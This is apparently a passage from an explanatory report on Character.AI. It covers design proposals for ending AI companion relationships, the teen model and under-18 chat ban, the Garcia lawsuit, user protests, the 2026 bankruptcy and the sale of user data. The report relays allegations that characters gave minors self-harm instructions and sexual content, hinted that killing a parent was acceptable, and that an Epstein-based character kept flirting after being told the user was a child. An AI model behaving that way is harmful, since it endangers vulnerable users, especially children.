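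The reply shows that users' distress is not enough reason to reverse a safety change. But it is a weak argument for making the change suddenly, because doctors taper some drugs when a patient has become dependent on them. It also doesn't apply to users whose attachment was harmless, who suffer from the change without needing its protection.

### Proposals for gentler endings

Namvarpour and colleagues propose design principles called CARE. Designers should plan for teenagers' comprehensive needs, including emotional ones, and be aware of attachment instead of assuming that every user has supportive people elsewhere. Chatbots should show respectful empathy by being supportive while staying honest about being machines. They should also be easy to exit, with natural stopping points in conversations and a way for users to save their place. If the company has to remove something, it should explain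 the removal or offer an alternative.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose building an ending into the relationship from the start. In their mock-ups, the companion is a cloud, which users know will not last. When a user has made progress with real people, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the cloud suggests that the relationship could end and reviews what the user has learned. Without a planned ending, a relationship may continue until the company ends it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) offers a reason to plan one, since it treats both the lack of natural endpoints and the risk of a product's closure as potentially harmful.

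Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend that companies phase in the changes they impose, perhaps by running the old and new models side by side, and that they let users export their chats in a readable format. Lai similarly suggests archives and optional access to old models.

Researchers have tested few of these proposals. Namvarpour and colleagues derived CARE from the Reddit posts and earlier design research without trying it on users, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not evaluated their designs. The option to restore an old companion helped in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, but participants only imagined the update. There is also some evidence for warning users in advance. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites a study in which warning people before the end of an immersive AI interaction reduced their feelings of loss compared with a sudden end, especially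 if they were strongly attached. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) concludes from the discontinuation of Moxie, a companion robot for children, that withdrawing a companion can be very distressing when a company has encouraged attachment without preparing users for the end.

The remedies could have side effects. One teenager in Namvarpour and colleagues' study knew that an update was coming and could not sleep for fear that "my lover might be gone by morning". Exported chats can prolong a loss. A user quoted by Poonsiriwong and colleagues repeatedly loaded old conversations into a chatbot to revive a companion, failed each time, and called this a "cyclical sequence of pain". A farewell scene might make users feel guilty about leaving, which would resemble the emotional pressure that De Freitas describes.

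A company also can't offer to restore a character it removed for being dangerous or unlicensed. It could still let users download their own side of the chats. Character.AI could have done this in October 2024, even after an immediate deletion, provided it had kept a copy of the chats.

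## How Character.AI treated teenagers and adults after the protest

In October 2024, some r/CharacterAI users asked for a restricted product for under-18s and a less censored one for adults. Over the next two years, Character.AI largely separated the two groups, giving teenagers their own model and later ending their open-ended conversations with characters. Adults gained less from this than those users had hoped, because separating them from minors required age checks and the company was running out of money.

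### The teen model of December 2024

The company announced the teen model on 12 December 2024, days after two Texas families sued it. According to Axios, the families alleged that characters had given instructions for self-harm, exposed their children, aged 17 and 11, to sexual content, and hinted that it was acceptable to kill a parent. They asked a court to take the service offline.

The company trained the new model to avoid sensitive or suggestive replies, even when users tried to prompt them. Adults kept the existing model. The company also stopped minors from editing characters' replies. Editing had let users get graphic material past the filter, and Setzer may have used it that way, but the change also took a writing tool from teenagers who only wanted to fix a plot.

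Jerry Ruoti, Character.AI's head of trust and safety, told Axios that parental controls were coming. Teenagers would also eventually lose the option to dismiss the notice that appeared after an hour-long session. Parental controls help only if a parent knows about the app, and the parents in both lawsuits said they had not known about it.

Separate models could protect minors without making the service worse for adults if the company knew which users were minors. Character.AI relied largely on the ages that users gave, so a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 would have got the adult model. *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), from the AI lawsuit site Bot Mutiny, quotes a court notice in which state attorneys general complained that minors had used the service "without adequate age verification from 2022 through 2025".

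Characters did not always adjust to what users told them, either. In October 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that a character based on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein continued to flirt with an adult reporter after she told it she was a child.

### The end of open-ended chat for under-18s

On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat with characters for users under 18 by 25 November. As Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, minors could chat for two hours a day at first, and the company would lower this limit over the following weeks. They could keep their accounts and would get other activities, such as making videos and stories with characters. SiliconANGLE's *After a death and lawsuits, Character.AI will ban teens* (2025) therefore overstated the change by saying that about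 10% of the service's 20 million users would leave the app.

The company's reasoning had changed since 2024. Its earlier measures had tried to remove bad content, but now it cited questions from regulators and the press about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". A filter can stop a sexual reply, but even a better filter will not prevent any harm that comes from attachment to a character or from the amount of chat, such as a friendly conversation that keeps a teenager up all night.

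The company did not say it had found such harm. It was facing several lawsuits and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into seven chatbot companies, and two senators had proposed banning companion chatbots for minors the day before. It may have both believed its argument and wanted to reduce its legal risk.

The argument may also apply to adults, who can lose sleep or friends to a character as easily as a 17-year-old can. One could argue that adults are entitled to take risks that society doesn't let children take, such as drinking alcohol. That is a good reason not to ban adults, but it doesn't make the product safe for them.

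This ending was gentler than the removals of October 2024, because teenagers had almost four weeks' notice and a limit that tightened gradually. The investment research firm Sacra says the company also brought in Koko to provide emotional support inside the app, and ThroughLine to provide a network of helplines and a guided exit for teenagers. These steps resemble what attachment researchers have recommended, but no one has published results on whether they reduced distress.

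To enforce the ban, the company introduced age assurance, which estimates or checks whether a user is an adult. An in-house tool estimated age from how people used the service and from account information such as email addresses. The company would also use an outside firm, Persona, which asked people to upload government identification.

### Reactions to the ban

r/CharacterAI did not divide neatly into angry teenagers and relieved adults. Harrison Dupré, in *Character.AI Users in Full Meltdown After Minors Banned From Chats*, found minors who were sad or furious, and who variously blamed parents, the developers and other teenagers. Others supported the ban. One called the app "a drug" and was glad to have it taken away after failing to quit. Another reported spending 13 hours a day on it and thought that it had stunted their social skills, but felt that they needed it and that it "kinda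 keeps me alive".

A ban could help the first of these teenagers and endanger the second, and an age check can't distinguish between them. The posts don't show how common either reaction was, and Harrison Dupré couldn't confirm anyone's age.

Many adults liked the idea of an app without children, whom they had long blamed for lowering its quality, but they objected to the age checks. One 20-year-old refused to give identification to a chatbot site and expected to leave. Others pointed to recent data leaks at the chat service Discord and the dating-safety app Tea. This is a stronger complaint than annoyance at a filter, because a leak could tie a person's legal name to an app on which they had confided intimate things. Estimating age from behavior spares most people from uploading identification, but the company must analyze how they use the service, and it will sometimes mistake an adult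 for a child.

Critics of the company had mixed reactions to the ban. Garcia called the plan for checking ages "meaningless" unless the company explained how it would work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). But her lawyer, Matthew Bergman, said that in 30 years of litigation he had not seen another company take responsibility in this way. Meetali Jain, who also represented families, called the ban a "good first step" but worried about the effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become dependent on characters. She also objected that the design features behind this dependence remained in place for adults, some of whom were vulnerable to them too.

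Jain's second objection suggests that any plan based on age can spare adults from rules written for children but does nothing for adults who are themselves at risk. Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, reports that the company took some steps for this group in 2026, outlining closer monitoring of conversations and better routes to mental health resources for users who expressed suicidal thoughts. If the detection works, such measures restrict harmless chat much less than a general ban on dark themes would.

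### How the Garcia case ended

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's lawsuit to go forward, but dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She treated Character.AI as a product under product liability law to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. She also let claims proceed against Google over its alleged part in developing the technology.

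The company had argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the suit. Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the model's output was speech. But she accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, so the court could consider the interests of people who enjoyed the characters. A later ruling might have established how far a court could restrict characters before infringing that right.

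Garcia, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026 without such a ruling. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI settled multiple lawsuits over self-harm and suicide early that year. The parties did not publish their terms. The settlement spared Garcia a trial but left undecided whether the app caused her son's death. Conway's order does not bind other courts.

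### The revolt of May 2026

By May 2026 users were protesting again, and this time most of them were presumably adults. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* describes hundreds of angry posts on r/CharacterAI and at least five other subreddits devoted to resisting the company or finding alternatives. Company staff had opened a thread for feedback on a new model, PipSqueak 2, and nearly all of the thread's 1,000 comments were negative. One user said the model narrated action but rarely took part in dialogue. The reporter had never seen a user base so uniformly upset.

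Safety explains only some of the grievances.

| Grievance | Most likely reason |
|---|---|
| More advertising | Revenue |
| Tighter usage limits for free users | Computing costs |
| Replacement of popular models by PipSqueak 2 | Probably computing costs |
| Heavy promotion of animated video characters | Mixed: a new product, and an activity open to teenagers |
| New filters | Probably safety or copyright |
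| Age checks | Safety and regulation |

The reason given for PipSqueak 2 is an inference. Colin Adams, Character.AI's chief executive, later told a court in a sworn declaration that the company had cut costs by adapting openly available models instead of developing its own, and by moving to cheaper computer chips. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarizes the declaration from 404 Media's reporting. A cheaper model could easily produce the flat characters that users had blamed on censorship in 2024.

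The new filters cast doubt on the idea that separating minors from adults would give adults more freedom, and the looser app that some adults remembered did not return. Minors had lost open-ended chat six months earlier, so protecting them was no longer an obvious reason to restrict adults' chats. The company may still have wanted to protect vulnerable adults or minors who had slipped past the age checks, or to avoid further lawsuits.

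### The bankruptcy and what the company told the court

On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets an American company keep operating while a court supervises its debts. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would look for a buyer. If no buyer would keep the platform running, the company would close it, and users would lose every character at once.

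In the announcement, Character.AI linked to support resources for anyone upset by the news. It also told users that they could export their data or delete their accounts, and that paid subscriptions would continue for now.

*Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) describes Adams's declaration in detail. The service had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of about two hours a day on it. Subscriptions brought in $2.8 million in August 2026, up from $0.6 million in January 2024. Advertising, introduced in mid-2025, brought in another $2.5 million. The service was still losing $8–9 million a month.

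Computing was the largest cost. It averaged $13.8 million a month in 2024, $10 million in 2025, and about $7 million from January to August 2026 ($56.1 million in total). Total monthly revenue peaked at $5.3 million, less than the average monthly computing bill in any of these periods.

Adams also blamed legal costs and investors' fear of litigation. According to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?*, he said 46 states and territories were investigating the company. But *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) notes that, by the company's own account, the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems. The revenue and computing figures support this. Adams worked for the company's financial adviser and had replaced a chief executive Disney had hired away, so he had less reason than a founder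 to defend the old business.

### Whether safety limits drove users away

The bankruptcy does not prove that the protesters were right or that the restrictions made the app fail. The service apparently shrank. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* gives 20 million monthly users for February 2025, compared with 12 million in the declaration. But Rijo points out that Adams did not say whether he measured the 12 million before or after the company removed teenagers from open-ended chat. The two figures may also count users differently.

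If the fall is real, the ban probably accounts for part of it, since teenagers who came to chat had little reason to stay. But about a tenth of the American accounts opened by March 2025 had a declared age under 18, and a tenth of 20 million is only 2 million users. The true share of minors was probably higher, because some had lied about their age. Advertising, usage limits and unpopular models could also have driven people away, and the reported filings give no way to separate these causes.

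Character.AI's revenue, however, more than doubled between mid-2025, when PYMNTS reported an annualized figure of about $30 million, and August 2026, after the ban and the May revolt. Much of the increase came from advertising and some from extra marketing, so it doesn't show that users were content, and it could hide a temporary dip. But a mass departure of paying adults over safety limits would be hard to reconcile with record subscription income.

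The evidence that weak safety hurt the business is somewhat stronger, because Adams named lawsuits and regulators among the causes. With stricter limits from the start, the company might have lost some users but faced fewer of those lawsuits. It would still have needed a way to pay for computing.

### The attorneys general and the sale

Two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court what they wanted from any buyer. Their conditions included age checks that did not rely only on declared birth dates, limits on open-ended chat for minors, safeguards for users in crisis, and the removal of characters that posed as doctors or therapists. They also wanted users to be able to delete their data before a sale, and they wanted limits on training models with users' chats.

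They did not think the company's own ban was enough. It covered only users whom the company had correctly identified as minors, left out the Stories feature, and "could be rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser". A buyer short of money would have an obvious reason to readmit teenagers, and perhaps little to stop it outside the states with laws against it.

The court did not adopt the conditions at the outset. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the draft contract for bidders included none of the nine conditions, although the court could still add protections when it approved a sale. In November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day and offered $10 million, as the opening bidder for the app and its data. The judge approved the LLC as lead bidder after the company revealed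 that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind it.

By then 42 attorneys general were objecting to the sale. It covered chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, along with IP addresses and the risk scores the company had given flagged users. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attorneys general complained the buyer would not have to follow the existing privacy policy or honor requests to delete data. They quoted that policy's statement that the company did not "sell personal information for monetary consideration". Bot Mutiny disputes part of their legal argument, saying that the bankruptcy safeguard they cited applies only when a company has promised not to transfer data, and that Character.AI had made no such promise. The court did appoint a privacy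 ombudsman to advise it on the sale.

The terms had improved by the time the auction ended. The company named Smirks and Pangs the winner, with a bid of over $32 million, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2 December 2026). Cash makes up $24.7 million of the bid, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay a further $20 million, mainly for a license to some of the company's technology. The new owner plans to keep the platform running, and existing users are to keep their accounts, characters and chat histories.

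The company also said that it would not transfer under-18 accounts, or data associated with them, to the buyer. This only partly answers the most serious objection, because if many minors registered as adults, as the attorneys general believe, the buyer will receive their chats too. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of that month.
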